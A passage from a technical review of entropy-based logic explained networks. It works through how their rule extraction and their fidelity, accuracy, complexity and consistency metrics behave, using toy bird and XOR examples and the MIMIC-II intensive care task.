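|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
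| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Their formula for z uses the AND sign (∧), but the operator is described as OR in the accompanying sentence, which matches the data. The negations of y and z were two further classes.

All three models had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and trained for 18,000 epochs, long enough to fit the eight rows completely. Model A was a standard network with an L1 penalty. Model B had an entropy layer but kept the L1 penalty. Model C had an entropy layer and the entropy penalty, with a temperature of 0.3. The penalty weight λ was 10⁻⁴ for all three.

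In model A, L1 removed some connections between features and hidden units, but the remaining weights did not show which features mattered for which class. Model B made this visible with an entropy layer, which gives each feature a score for each class. But x₃ had a score of about 0.99 for y, although y is the XOR of x₁ and x₂ and does not depend on x₃. Model C removed the redundant features, and its formulas matched the true functions.

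In model B, x₃'s score of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.3 means that its γ was within 0.003 of the largest γ. After 18,000 epochs, L1 regularization had left an unnecessary feature with almost the same total weight as the most important one.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that L1 does not sufficiently penalise features that are uncorrelated with the class. Their example does not quite fit this description, because x₃ and y have a correlation of −1/3 over the eight rows, and y is 0 in both rows where x₃ is 1. A network can therefore use x₃ as evidence against y, even though x₁ and x₂ already determine y. The entropy penalty removed a redundant feature with some predictive value, which is arguably harder than removing an uncorrelated one. Such features are common in medical data, where many measurements overlap.

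The data alone could not determine the formula. The eight rows contain only seven of the sixteen possible combinations, and x₃ is never 1 when x₁ or x₂ is 1, so "x₁ XOR x₂, and not x₃" fits every row as well as plain XOR does. The entropy penalty led to the shorter formula, which happened to be the one that generated the data. If the longer formula had been the true function, preferring the shorter one would have given wrong answers for combinations outside the table.

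The comparison also uses only one dataset and gives both penalties the same λ, although they are on different scales. The entropy of four shares cannot exceed ln 4 (about 1.39), while the L1 penalty has no upper limit. A stronger or weaker L1 penalty might have treated x₃ differently. The experiment is therefore evidence that the entropy penalty can find small sets of concepts that L1 misses, but it does not establish how often this happens.

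In the introduction to their software library, Barbiero and colleagues add 100 dummy features to the XOR problem, all of them always 0. The network recovers the correct four-term formula, which contains none of the dummies. Correlated features such as x₃ are a better test, because the dummies are easy to discard. A feature that is always 0 contributes nothing to the hidden values whatever its weights, so dropping it has almost no effect on the error term.

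### Concepts that leave the rule but not the network

The mask only decides which columns go into the truth table used to derive the formula. It is not used in the forward pass, where the network still receives the scaled inputs α̃ⱼcⱼ. A concept with a score of 0.49 is therefore left out of the rule, but the network still receives its value multiplied by 0.49.

This can be enough to make the rule useless. Take the invented species once more, with only the bill and the crest as concepts and a temperature of 0.7. Let the layer have three hidden units, each with a weight of 1 for the bill and 0.83 for the crest. The sums γ are then 3.0 and 2.5. The crest trails by 0.5, just outside the margin, and its score is 0.49. Its effective weight in each hidden unit is 0.49 × 0.83, or about 0.41, so every unit receives

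z = bill + 0.41 · crest

plus its own bias. With biases of 0, −0.41 and −1, the later layers can compute

y = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.41) − ReLU(z − 1)) / 0.41

This gives the right answer for all four kinds of bird:

| black bill | crest | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The network computes XOR without error, but the mask keeps only the bill. If the four kinds are equally common, no formula that uses only the bill can match the network's output more than half the time.

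The entropy penalty does not prevent this. The shares in this network have an entropy of 0.63, lower than the 0.69 of a network that gives both concepts equal weight and would therefore have a correct rule. If both networks predict equally well, the one with the useless rule has the lower loss. The loss contains no term for agreement between network and formula.

Barbiero and colleagues have a safeguard outside the loss. They chose λ and τ on validation data so that both the network and its formula would predict the true class well. Settings that often produced networks like this one would have done badly in that search. In model C, the relevant features also had scores close to 1 and the redundant ones close to 0, and with such scores the mask changes very little.

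Even low scores can add up when there are many concepts. Suppose that at τ = 0.7 one concept has a γ of 3.0 and 100 others have 0.9 each. Each of the 100 has a score of only 0.05 and an effective total weight of about 0.045. Together they have an effective weight of about 4.5, compared with 3.0 for the only concept in the rule. If they tend to be true together and their weights point the same way, they can outweigh it. The entropy penalty does help in this case, because it is computed from the shares α, and the leading concept's share is only 17%. The entropy is close to its maximum, so a large enough λ would push the small concepts down further.

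Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, say the entropy layer learns a mask over the inputs for each class. That is accurate for the formula, but the network has only the gradual scores. They also object that formulas from truth tables are not guaranteed to match the model, because they are extracted after training. The gradual scores are one possible cause of such a mismatch.

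One remedy would be to apply the mask to the network as well, by setting every score below 0.5 to zero after training, so that the dropped concepts could no longer influence the prediction. The XOR network above would then lose the crest, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, which would at least make the problem visible. The equations of Barbiero and colleagues do not include this step.

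## From selected concepts to a formula

After training, the entropy layer provides a short list of concepts for each class, and a separate procedure turns the list into a formula. Like the extraction from a μ network, this procedure works only from the network's inputs and outputs. For one class, Barbiero and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run every example through the network, and round each concept score and the output for the class to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.
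2. Delete the columns of all concepts that the mask leaves out.
3. Stack the results into a table with one row per example and the network's rounded output in the last column. This is the empirical truth table.
4. Write each row with output 1 as a minterm.
5. Rank the minterms by their support, the number of examples that satisfy them.
6. Start with the highest-ranked minterm and keep adding the next one with OR, as long as this makes the formula more accurate on validation data.
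7. If the result is too long, simplify it with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

Each minterm from step 4 is an example-level formula, because it describes a single bird or patient. Joining minterms with OR gives a class-level formula. Ciravegna and colleagues also allow a level in between, where the user picks any group of examples and joins only their minterms.

An example-level formula contains every concept that the mask keeps, including those that did not affect the prediction. It therefore describes the bird, but may not give the shortest reason for the prediction.

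### A table worked to its final formula

Take another invented species, for which the mask keeps the black bill, the crest and the long tail but drops the spotted breast. The network has processed 100 birds. Grouping equal rows gives this table:

| black bill | crest | long tail | birds accepted | birds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
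| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The network accepted at least one bird in each of the first four rows, so there are four minterms. Their order of support is the order of the table. To decide how many to keep, we need validation data, here 50 more birds of known species. Of these, 24 satisfy none of the minterms, and none of the 24 belongs to the species. The other 26 are distributed like this:

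| minterm added | support | validation birds in the species | validation birds outside it | accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill ∧ crest ∧ ¬tail | 20 | 10 | 0 | 76% |
| bill ∧ crest ∧ tail | 14 | 7 | 0 | 90% |
| ¬bill ∧ crest ∧ tail | 12 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| bill ∧ ¬crest ∧ ¬tail | 4 | 0 | 3 | 92% |

The fourth minterm lowers the accuracy, so the procedure leaves it out. The formula is

(bill ∧ crest ∧ ¬tail) ∨ (bill ∧ crest ∧ tail) ∨ (¬bill ∧ crest ∧ tail)

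Quine–McCluskey now looks for pairs of minterms that differ in exactly one concept. The first two differ only in the tail, so they merge into bill ∧ crest. The last two differ only in the bill, so they merge into crest ∧ tail. No further merger is possible. The algorithm then selects the smallest set of merged terms that covers all the original minterms, and in this case it needs both:

(bill ∧ crest) ∨ (crest ∧ tail)

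This has four terms instead of nine and gives the same answer for every combination of the three concepts.

The software does not follow these steps exactly. PyTorch, Explain!'s *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs* documents one function that combines the three best example-level formulas and by default tries all seven combinations of them. A second function accepts up to 1,000 formulas and by default does not try every combination, which would be impossible with so many.

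Both functions simplify a formula only if the user requests it, and both have an option to accept the simplified formula only if it reaches 100% accuracy. The library's own simplification can probably change what a formula means, because an algorithm that preserves logical equivalence, such as Quine–McCluskey, would not need this condition.

### Accuracy about the class, or about the network?

The validation step compares the formula with the true classes, not the network's predictions. *Get logic explanations from the neural model* (PyTorch, Explain!) lists "target labels to validate logic formulas" among the inputs. The procedure therefore favors minterms that match the birds' true classes, even where the network misclassifies the birds.

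If the network in the worked example had accepted all four birds with a black bill, no crest and a short tail, it would consistently misclassify such birds, since none of the three in the validation data belongs to the species. The validation step would still drop the minterm, so the formula would be more accurate than the network. Someone reading the formula to find the network's mistakes would miss this one.

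Ciravegna and colleagues defend leaving out infrequent minterms because these may come from outliers, and they compare including them to overfitting. That is a good reason if the formula is meant to classify new birds. If it is meant to describe the network, one could run the same search with the network's own predictions on the validation examples as the target, which would not require labels.

### Rows that never occur

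A complete truth table for three concepts has eight rows, but the worked example has six. The rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are missing because no bird had a long tail without a crest. The final formula is false for both, since the procedure adds minterms only for observed rows with output 1 and so treats a missing row like an observed row with output 0.

One could also leave the missing rows open. Engineers who simplify circuits with Quine–McCluskey call such rows "don't cares" and let the algorithm choose whichever value gives the shorter formula. In the example, it could then merge all four rows with a long tail, and the result would be

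(bill ∧ crest) ∨ tail

This formula has three terms and gives the same answers as the four-term version on all 100 birds. But it accepts a long-tailed bird without a crest, which the longer formula rejects. The data provide no reason to prefer either answer. The choice matters most when many combinations are impossible, as with handwritten digits, where no image shows both a 2 and a 4.

Running the network on the missing rows would partly settle the matter, but the network also takes the spotted breast as an input, so one would have to choose a value for a concept that the formula doesn't mention. The number of missing rows also grows quickly with the number of kept concepts. With ten concepts the table has 1,024 rows, so even a dataset with 500 different rows would leave more than half of it empty.

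### Equal rows with opposite predictions

In the worked example, twelve birds share the row (0, 1, 1), and the network accepts nine of them and rejects three. An ordinary truth table has one output for each combination, but here the outputs can differ because of rounding, or because the network still receives the spotted-breast concept, which may decide the close cases.

Barbiero and colleagues discuss a harmless effect of rounding. The scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both round to (0, 1), so two examples with these scores have the same example-level formula. They suggest splitting a concept into several finer ones to distinguish such examples. "Bill length", for instance, could become "short bill", "medium bill" and "long bill". Splitting helps with rounding but not with concepts that the mask drops. It also adds columns, which add more rows that never occur.

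Opposite predictions are more serious because they contradict the equivalence that the method is meant to deliver. Barbiero and colleagues state it as

∀ĉ ∈ Ĉ: φ(ĉ) ↔ f̄(ĉ)

where ĉ is a list of rounded values for the kept concepts, Ĉ the set of all such lists, φ the formula, and f̄ the network's rounded output. The notation assumes that ĉ determines the output. For the row (0, 1, 1), f̄(ĉ) would have to be both 0 and 1. Whatever value the formula has for this row, it disagrees with the network on at least three birds. The "for all" therefore fails on the very data that produced the formula.

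The table shows how bad the failure must be. Let n₁ be the number of accepted examples in a row and n₀ the number of rejected ones. A formula has to give all of them the same answer, so the best it can do is side with the majority. The highest possible fidelity on N examples is

(sum of max(n₁, n₀) over all distinct rows) / N

In the example, this is (20 + 14 + 9 + 3 + 20 + 30)/100, or 96%. The final formula reaches this limit. Taken literally, the definition of Barbiero and colleagues would give a formula with 94% fidelity. It joins the minterms of all rows with output 1, so a single accepted bird would be enough to include the fourth minterm. The selection in step 6 can therefore improve fidelity, although its purpose is to improve accuracy.

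This limit is easy to compute before writing any formula, and a low value would indicate that rounding or the mask has removed something the network uses. It is informative only if rows repeat, because the limit is always 100% when every row is different.

### Which way the arrow points

The equivalence above relates the formula to the network's output. Ciravegna and colleagues relate it to the class itself and offer three kinds of rule, each with its own training loss. Let y be the true label, 1 for a bird of the species and 0 for any other, and let f be the network's output between 0 and 1:

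| rule | loss for one example | loss at f = 0.7 if y = 1 | loss at f = 0.7 if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class → formula | max(0, y − f) | 0.30 | 0 |
| formula → class | max(0, f − y) | 0 | 0.70 |
| class ↔ formula | −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f) | 0.36 | 1.20 |

With "class → formula", training penalises only low outputs for members of the class. The formula is then meant as a necessary condition, so a bird that fails it cannot belong to the species. A doctor could use such a rule to exclude a disease. With "formula → class", training penalises only high outputs for non-members. The formula is meant as a sufficient condition, which would let the doctor confirm a disease but not exclude it. The two-way rule uses cross-entropy, which penalises both errors.

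Each one-way loss has a trivial solution, because a network can avoid low outputs for members by always outputting 1, or high outputs for non-members by always outputting 0. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore require further restrictions on the network, such as a fixed bias or no biases. The sum of the two one-way losses is |y − f|, which no constant output can bring to 0 if the data contain both classes.

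The extraction procedure is the same in all three cases. The arrow in the formula depends on the loss the user chose for training, and no later step checks whether the arrow holds. A network that misclassifies a tenth of the birds in its training set still yields a formula with a two-way arrow.

Scoring a one-way rule as a material implication, which is an option in PyTorch, Explain!, can overstate how well the rule holds. A material implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If there are 200 equally common bird species, then for any given species, 99.5% of birds belong to a different one. The rule "class → formula" is true for all of those birds, so it scores at least 99.5% even if the formula is never satisfied.

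### In what sense the rules are first-order

Barbiero, Ciravegna and their colleagues describe their formulas as first-order logic. Propositional logic, the simpler system, combines whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. First-order logic adds variables for objects, quantifiers such as "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and predicates, which can describe one object, as in crest(x), or relate several, as in parent(y, x). "Every bird has a parent" needs both quantifiers and a predicate that relates two objects, and is written as ∀x ∃y parent(y, x).

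The extracted rules use very little of first-order logic. They have one variable, one "for all" and only one-place predicates. Checking "∀c: member(c) ↔ crest(c)" on three birds means evaluating the propositional formula "member ↔ crest" three times. The quantifier adds the claim that the formula also applies to other birds, but it does not allow the formula to mention a second object.

Relations can therefore enter a rule only as part of a concept. One concept in the bird data of Barbiero and colleagues is "bill length about the same as head". Whoever labels the photographs makes this comparison, and the classifier receives a single score, so the rule cannot compare the bill with anything else.

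Learning rules about several objects is the aim of inductive logic programming. Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, give this example for objects in a photograph:

Person(X) ← Inside(X, Y₁) ∧ Car(Y₁) ∧ On(Y₂, X) ∧ Clothing(Y₂)

It means that X is a person if X is inside a car and has clothing on it. The arrow points the same way as in "formula → class". A list of concepts for the whole photograph, such as "contains a car" and "contains clothing", cannot replace this rule because it doesn't record which objects are inside or on which others. A separate concept for every pair of objects would not work well either, because twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs for each relation, and "object 7" is a different thing in the next photograph.

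The Neural Logic Inductive Learning system represents each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per object and a 1 wherever the relation holds. Multiplying the matrix for "inside" by a vector that marks X gives a vector that marks everything X is inside. The system can therefore compute candidates for Y₁ from X instead of trying every object. It follows a path through several relations by multiplying by each relation's matrix in turn.

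Training then chooses which relations to follow, which predicates to apply at the end of each path, and how to combine the results with AND and NOT. During training, the system takes weighted averages over all the options so that it can learn by gradient descent. Afterward, it keeps only the option with the largest weight at each choice, which leaves an explicit rule. Yang and Song report the accuracy of these explicit rules rather than the weighted averages.

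They applied the system to Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects and relations, and learned rules for 150 kinds of object. The rules ranked the correct kind first in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for a neural network that used visual features and 40% for a baseline that guessed the most frequent kind for the relation. The rules ranked the correct kind among the first five in 52% of cases, compared with 81% for the neural network. The rules thus almost never ranked the correct kind second to fifth, perhaps because a rule that fails gives little indication of how close it came.

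The extra expressive power requires a different kind of annotation, since a person or another model must first identify the objects and their relations. The rules also describe patterns in these annotations, not how an image classifier computes its output. The rule for "person" could be correct for nearly every photograph even if a classifier recognised people by their faces.

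## How the rules are tested, and what the tests can miss

An extracted formula can disagree with the true classes or with the network's predictions, so it needs testing on examples not used in training. Barbiero and colleagues did this on four tasks: predicting which intensive care patients recover, distinguishing electoral democracies from other regimes, distinguishing even from odd handwritten digits, and identifying 200 bird species.

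They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five times, each time with a different part held back for testing. Each run produces its own network and its own formulas. The reported figures are means over the five runs, with a standard error to show how precise each mean is. Decision trees, Bayesian rule lists and ψ networks went through the same procedure. There are six measures:

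| measure | how it is computed |
|---|---|
| model accuracy | how often the network predicts the true class |
| explanation accuracy | the F1 score of each class's formula against the true class, averaged over classes |
| fidelity | how well the formula's answers match the network's predictions |
| complexity | the number of terms after conversion to disjunctive normal form |
| extraction time | the time to train the model plus the time to extract the formulas |
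| consistency | how often the same concepts recur in the formulas from the five runs |

The F1 score of a formula is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of members of the class that the formula accepts, FP the number of non-members it accepts, and FN the number of members it rejects. Non-members that the formula correctly rejects don't affect the score.

### Faithful but wrong, accurate but unfaithful

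A formula can do well on fidelity and badly on explanation accuracy, or the reverse. Here are eight birds, some of which belong to an invented species, with two possible rules:

| number of birds | true class | network | rule A | rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A gives the network's answer for every bird, so its fidelity is 100%. It is wrong about three of the eight birds, and its F1 score is 4/7, or 57%. Rule B has an F1 score of 100% but agrees with the network on only five birds, a fidelity of 62.5%. Rule B is more useful to a birdwatcher, but someone checking the network for mistakes needs rule A, because rule B reproduces none of the network's three mistakes.

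With two classes, the accuracies of the network and the rule limit how often they can disagree. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, because each example has only one wrong answer. If the network is right on a share a of examples and the rule on a share b, they agree on a share between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For example, if each is right on 79% of examples, they could agree on anywhere from 58% to 100% of them, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the rule describes the network.

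### Two accuracies on different scales

Trees and rule lists allow a check on the measures themselves. Their rules are the model, so model accuracy and explanation accuracy ought to coincide if they measure the same thing. The table sets the explanation accuracies of Barbiero and colleagues beside the model accuracies in the thesis of Ciravegna, a co-author:

| task | tree: model accuracy | tree: explanation accuracy | rule list: model accuracy | rule list: explanation accuracy |
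|---|---|---|---|---|
| intensive care | 77.53% | 69.15% | 76.40% | 70.59% |
| political regimes | 85.61% | 85.45% | 91.23% | 91.21% |
| digits | 99.75% | 99.74% | 99.80% | 99.79% |
| birds | 81.62% | 89.36% | 90.79% | 96.02% |

The two measures are nearly equal on the regime and digit data. Explanation accuracy is six to eight points lower on the intensive care data and five to eight points higher on the bird data, even though these models required no extraction.

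Unequal class sizes can explain the lower figures. Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover, and a rule predicts recovery for 75 of them and for 15 of the 20 who die. The rule is right for 80 patients, so its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 score is 88% for recovery and only 33% for death, for an average of 61%.

For the birds, a likely explanation is that each species' score averages two F1 scores, one for members and one for non-members. Almost every bird is a non-member of any given species, so the non-member score is close to 100%. A tree that scores about 80% on members would then average about 90%, close to the figure in the table.

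This affects how to read the entropy network's results. On intensive care, its model accuracy was 79.05% and its explanation accuracy 66.93%. The extraction may not account for all of this 12-point difference, since a decision tree shows an 8-point difference without any extraction. On birds, the formulas seem to classify better than the network (95.24% against 92.95%), which is probably also an effect of the scoring.

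Comparisons between methods also depend on each method's settings. Barbiero and colleagues tuned the entropy network for both kinds of accuracy. They limited the decision trees to a height of 5, or 30 for the bird dataset, to keep the rules short. Taller trees might have classified better but produced longer rules. They left the rule lists at their default settings because tuning them would have taken too much computation.

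The baseline for measuring how much accuracy networks lose by being explainable is also unclear. For the intensive care and regimes tasks, the 2021 paper describes the baseline as a network with an ordinary first layer. Ciravegna describes it as the entropy network with λ set to 0, which removes the penalty but keeps the layer that scales the concepts. Both give the same accuracies, 77.81% and 94.53%, so one description is probably wrong. The comparison may therefore measure the loss from the whole layer or only from the penalty.

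### Fidelity when a class is rare

A formula that is never true can have high fidelity, just as it can score highly as a one-way rule. With 200 equally common bird species, such a formula agrees with a perfect classifier for one species on 99.5% of birds.

The entropy network's bird formulas had a fidelity of 99.86%. Whether this is impressive depends on how Barbiero and colleagues averaged it, which neither their paper nor the software documentation specifies. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics* lists functions for accuracy, complexity and consistency, but none for fidelity. The accuracy function tests one class at a time, as does the example code for the torch_explain package.

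Suppose first that fidelity is the share of cases where the formulas and the network agree, averaged over species. In 10,000 comparisons of a bird with a species, the network accepts about 50. A fidelity of 99.86% means that the formulas disagree with the network on 14 of the 10,000. If the formulas also accept 50, they miss seven that the network accepts and accept seven that it rejects. Both then accept the same 43, so the F1 score between them is 86/(86 + 14), or 86%.

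If fidelity is instead an average of F1 scores for members and non-members, as explanation accuracy appears to be, the score for members must be about 99.7%. That allows only about 0.3 disagreements in 10,000 comparisons. Depending on how fidelity is calculated, 99.86% could therefore mean that the formulas miss about one in seven of the birds the network accepts, or almost none of them.

Scoring the never-true formula in the same way would show which reading is correct, because it would score 99.5% under plain agreement and about 50% under the averaged F1. Such a baseline is also useful with only two classes. If a network predicts recovery for three quarters of its patients, the rule "everyone recovers" agrees with it 75% of the time.

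Testing each class separately also misses conflicts between formulas. If each of the 200 formulas wrongly accepts 0.1% of other species' birds, a bird satisfies about 0.2 wrong formulas on average. A user who needs one answer would often have to choose between two species, even though each formula scores very well on its own.

### "Out-of-distribution" fidelity

Barbiero and colleagues title their table of fidelity results "Out-of-distribution fidelity". In machine learning, this phrase usually refers to data from a different source than the training data, such as patients from another hospital. Ciravegna explains in the thesis that here it means "computed on unseen test data". The test examples were new to the network but came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the table reports what is usually called in-distribution fidelity.

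The extraction makes a formula false for every combination of concepts missing from the truth table. Test examples from the same source mostly repeat the combinations seen in training, so they rarely show whether the network's output would differ from the formula's on the missing ones. A harder test on the political-regime data, which cover 202 countries from 1789 to 2020, would hold whole countries or all recent decades out of training.

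Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, are harder still. Another part of Ciravegna's thesis uses logical rules to detect them. These rules are known in advance rather than extracted, and training pushes the classifier to respect them. The classifier follows them on data like the training data but may not on altered inputs, so a violated rule is a reason to reject the prediction.

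This defence relies on the fact that a network and a rule can agree on ordinary data and disagree elsewhere. Extracted formulas can disagree with their networks in the same way, and rounding adds to the problem. An attacker could change the scores given to the |c₁ − c₂| network from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3), which would change its prediction but not the formula's answer. Or the attacker could lower one score from 0.51 to 0.49, which might change the formula's answer but barely affect the network's output. High fidelity on ordinary test data does not rule out either case.

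### Does the network use the concepts in the rule?

Suppose that in some dataset the birds with black bills are exactly the birds with black legs. A network that depends only on the legs can then give the same answer for every bird as the formula "black bill". The formula has 100% fidelity, even though it refers to a concept the network doesn't use.

The entropy layer makes such a mix-up less likely but does not exclude it, since concepts below the threshold still reach the later layers. To find out, one can intervene on the concept scores, changing one and leaving the others as they are:

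| black bill | black legs | occurs in the data | formula | network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The formula and the network agree on both rows that occur and disagree on both that don't. For this test, the user can edit the scores directly, as Koh and colleagues did with their concept bottleneck models, so no unusual bird is needed.

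A full test would edit concepts and check whether the network's prediction responds as the formula implies. The prediction should stay the same when the edited concept is not in the formula, and it should switch when the edit switches the formula between true and false. The share of edits with the expected result would give the formula's fidelity under intervention, which none of the six measures provides.

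Some edits produce impossible cases. Barbiero and colleagues converted continuous medical measurements into categories, so a patient's age becomes several concepts, such as "high age". Switching that concept off without switching another on creates a patient with no age, so the whole group has to be changed together. A network's answer for a digit that is both a 2 and a 4 is also weak evidence of how it classifies real digits. Removing a history of stroke from a patient's record is a better test, because some real patients have similar records but no history of stroke.

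An intervention also tests only the classifier that takes concepts as input. If the concept predictor gives a high score for "black bill" because of water in the background, changing that score won't reveal the error, and one would have to change the photograph instead.

### Complexity, time and the reader

The complexity measure counts every occurrence of a concept. For example, in the introduction to their software library, Barbiero and colleagues give the XOR formula a complexity of 4, although it contains only two concepts. The 2021 paper labels the figures in its appendix as terms per minterm, but they must be totals for the whole formula, because the figure for digits is 50 and a minterm over ten digits can have at most ten terms.

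When there are several classes, the reported rule length is an average across them. The bird formulas average 3.74 terms, so the complete set for 200 species has about 750. The average is a fair measure for someone who wants to know why a photograph was classified as a particular species of albatross, but less so for someone who wants to check the entire classifier.

Converting every model into disjunctive normal form puts the alternatives at a disadvantage when their lengths are compared. A rule list uses "else" to avoid repeating earlier conditions, but the converted form has to spell them out. The rule lists for digits averaged 1,352 terms after conversion. A user would read the original list, which is much shorter.

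Trees are penalised differently. In the tree formula printed for intensive care, the first two paths share four tests and differ only in whether a first-day measurement is normal. Both lead to "recover", so that measurement makes no difference and the ten terms can be reduced to four. The simplification step available when extracting formulas from entropy networks would have made this reduction. Ciravegna calls tree formulas useless as explanations because their complexity is "never below 100 terms", but the averages in the 2021 paper are between 30.2 and 66.6.

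Barbiero and colleagues compare methods on both complexity and explanation accuracy by checking which ones are dominated. A method is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They state that the entropy network is never dominated. This is a weak requirement for the method with the shortest formulas, which can't be dominated however inaccurate its formulas are. The entropy network had the shortest formulas on every task except digits. On digits, the claim is inconsistent with the results in their appendix, where the tree's formulas were both shorter (47.5 terms against 50) and more accurate (99.74% against 99.62%).

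None of the six measures involves a human reader. Barbiero and colleagues put the most terms that laypeople can handle at about nine, citing research on short-term memory, including George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". But someone with a formula on paper does not have to remember it. How hard a formula is to understand also depends on what its terms mean. "Black bill" is easy to check, but one term in a formula about political regimes can stand for an index that summarises many judgements about a country.

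A more direct test would show people the formula and some new cases, and ask them to predict the network's output. Comparing their predictions with those of people who had no formula, or had importance scores instead, would measure how much the formula helps. XOR and an AND of four concepts both have a complexity of 4, and the same experiment could test whether people find them equally easy to use.

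Extraction time is easier to measure. The paper's summary describes training an entropy network as "only slightly" slower than training a tree, which understates the difference. The appendix gives times of 23 seconds against 0.06 for intensive care and 172 against 8 for birds, so the entropy network was between about 20 and almost 400 times slower. It was still much faster than rule lists, which took about three days on birds. Because the measure includes both training and extraction, it does not show how long a user with a trained network would wait for a formula.

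### Consistency across the four tasks

If retraining on slightly different data produces a formula with different concepts, a user has less reason to treat any one formula as a finding about patients or birds. Barbiero and colleagues measure consistency by counting how often the same concepts recur across the five runs. The consistency function in PyTorch Explain is described as the average frequency of concepts in a list of formulas.

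Suppose the bill appears in all five formulas, the crest in three, and the long tail and the spotted breast in one each. If frequency means the share of formulas that contain a concept, the frequencies are 100%, 60%, 20% and 20%, and the consistency is 50%. The consistency cannot fall below 20%, because every concept on the list appears in at least one of the five formulas.

The results for the four methods are:

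| task | entropy network | tree | rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intensive care | 28.75% | 40.49% | 30.48% | 27.62% |
| political regimes | 46.25% | 72.00% | 73.33% | 38.00% |
| digits | 100.00% | 41.67% | 100.00% | 96.00% |
| birds | 35.52% | 21.47% | 42.86% | 41.43% |

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that rule lists are the most consistent, "closely followed" by the entropy network. Averaged over all four tasks, rule lists score 61.7% and the entropy network 52.6%, but the network ranks second only because of the digit task, where each of its formulas contains all ten digits and so the list of concepts cannot vary. On each of the other three tasks, it ranks third of the four methods. Without the digit task, its average is 36.8%, compared with 44.7% for trees and 48.9% for rule lists.

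The trees may be more consistent than their scores on digits and birds suggest. A tree's terms contain thresholds, such as "one < 0.54". In the formulas Barbiero and colleagues print, the thresholds are always 0.5 for intensive care and regimes, where the trees do well, but they vary for digits and birds. If the count treats "one < 0.54" and "one < 0.50" as different concepts, a tree that tests the same digits in every run will still look inconsistent. The trees' score on birds is barely above the minimum of 20%, as one would expect if this happened often.

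Longer formulas, on the other hand, have an advantage. If every formula picked a share p of the concepts at random, the expected consistency over five runs would be about

p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

Random formulas using three of the 90 concepts in the intensive care data would score about 21%, and those using 20 would score about 31%. Tree formulas are much longer than the entropy network's, so length may account for part of their lead on these data. Length is unlikely to explain their lead on political regimes, 72.00% against 46.25%, where random choice would give either method a far lower score.

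Even so, 28.75% on intensive care is low. A concept that appeared in at least one of the five formulas appeared in only 1.4 of them on average. The training sets were also quite similar, since each used four of the five parts and any two shared three (apart from the examples set aside for validation).

Networks that behave similarly can still get a low score. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one run may select the first and another run the second, even though their formulas give almost the same answers. The score also ignores how a formula combines its concepts. "Bill AND crest", "bill OR crest" and the XOR of the two would count as perfectly consistent because they contain the same concepts, even though they can give different answers. Applying all five formulas to the same test examples would show how often they agree.

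The length of the formulas can also change between repetitions. In the main experiment on political regimes, they averaged 3.10 terms. In a separate experiment on the effects of λ and τ, the same settings gave an average of 1.60. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 94.51% and 94.86%.

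## Intensive care: predicting who recovers

In the intensive care task, the network predicts whether a patient will recover or die. The entropy network had lower accuracy, fidelity and consistency on this task than on the other three. Ciravegna and colleagues, who tested the ψ, μ and ReLU networks on the same task, specify that the outcome is the patient's state 28 days after admission.

The records come from MIMIC-II, a public database covering 32,536 patients and 40,426 admissions to intensive care at a single hospital. It contains laboratory results, medication, fluid balance, doctors' notes and reports on x-rays and scans. Barbiero and colleagues removed the text, all time series and every record with a missing value. They also split the continuous measurements into categories such as "low", "normal" and "high". The classifier takes the resulting 90 concepts directly as input.

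Removing incomplete records may exclude some of the most severe cases, because a patient who dies within hours of arriving may never have had all the tests.

The experiment also probably used far fewer than 32,536 patients. One of the extracted rules contains a variable named iv_day_1, which appears in a smaller extract from MIMIC-II on PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data. The extract, *Indwelling arterial catheter clinical data from the MIMIC II database*, describes 1,776 patients with respiratory failure and stable circulation. Researchers used it to study whether a catheter in an artery affects survival. The main outcome in the data is death within 28 days, the same period that Ciravegna and colleagues give.

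The accuracies also suggest a small dataset. Every model accuracy that Ciravegna and colleagues report for these records matches a whole number of patients out of 890, rounded to two decimals. The decision tree's 77.53%, for example, is 690/890. With the full database, the test sets would together have held more than 30,000 patients, and this pattern would be an unlikely coincidence. If the experiment did use the extract, the rules describe patients who were on a ventilator on their first day, and may not apply to intensive care patients in general.

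### The two rules

Barbiero and colleagues print the formulas from the first of their five runs:

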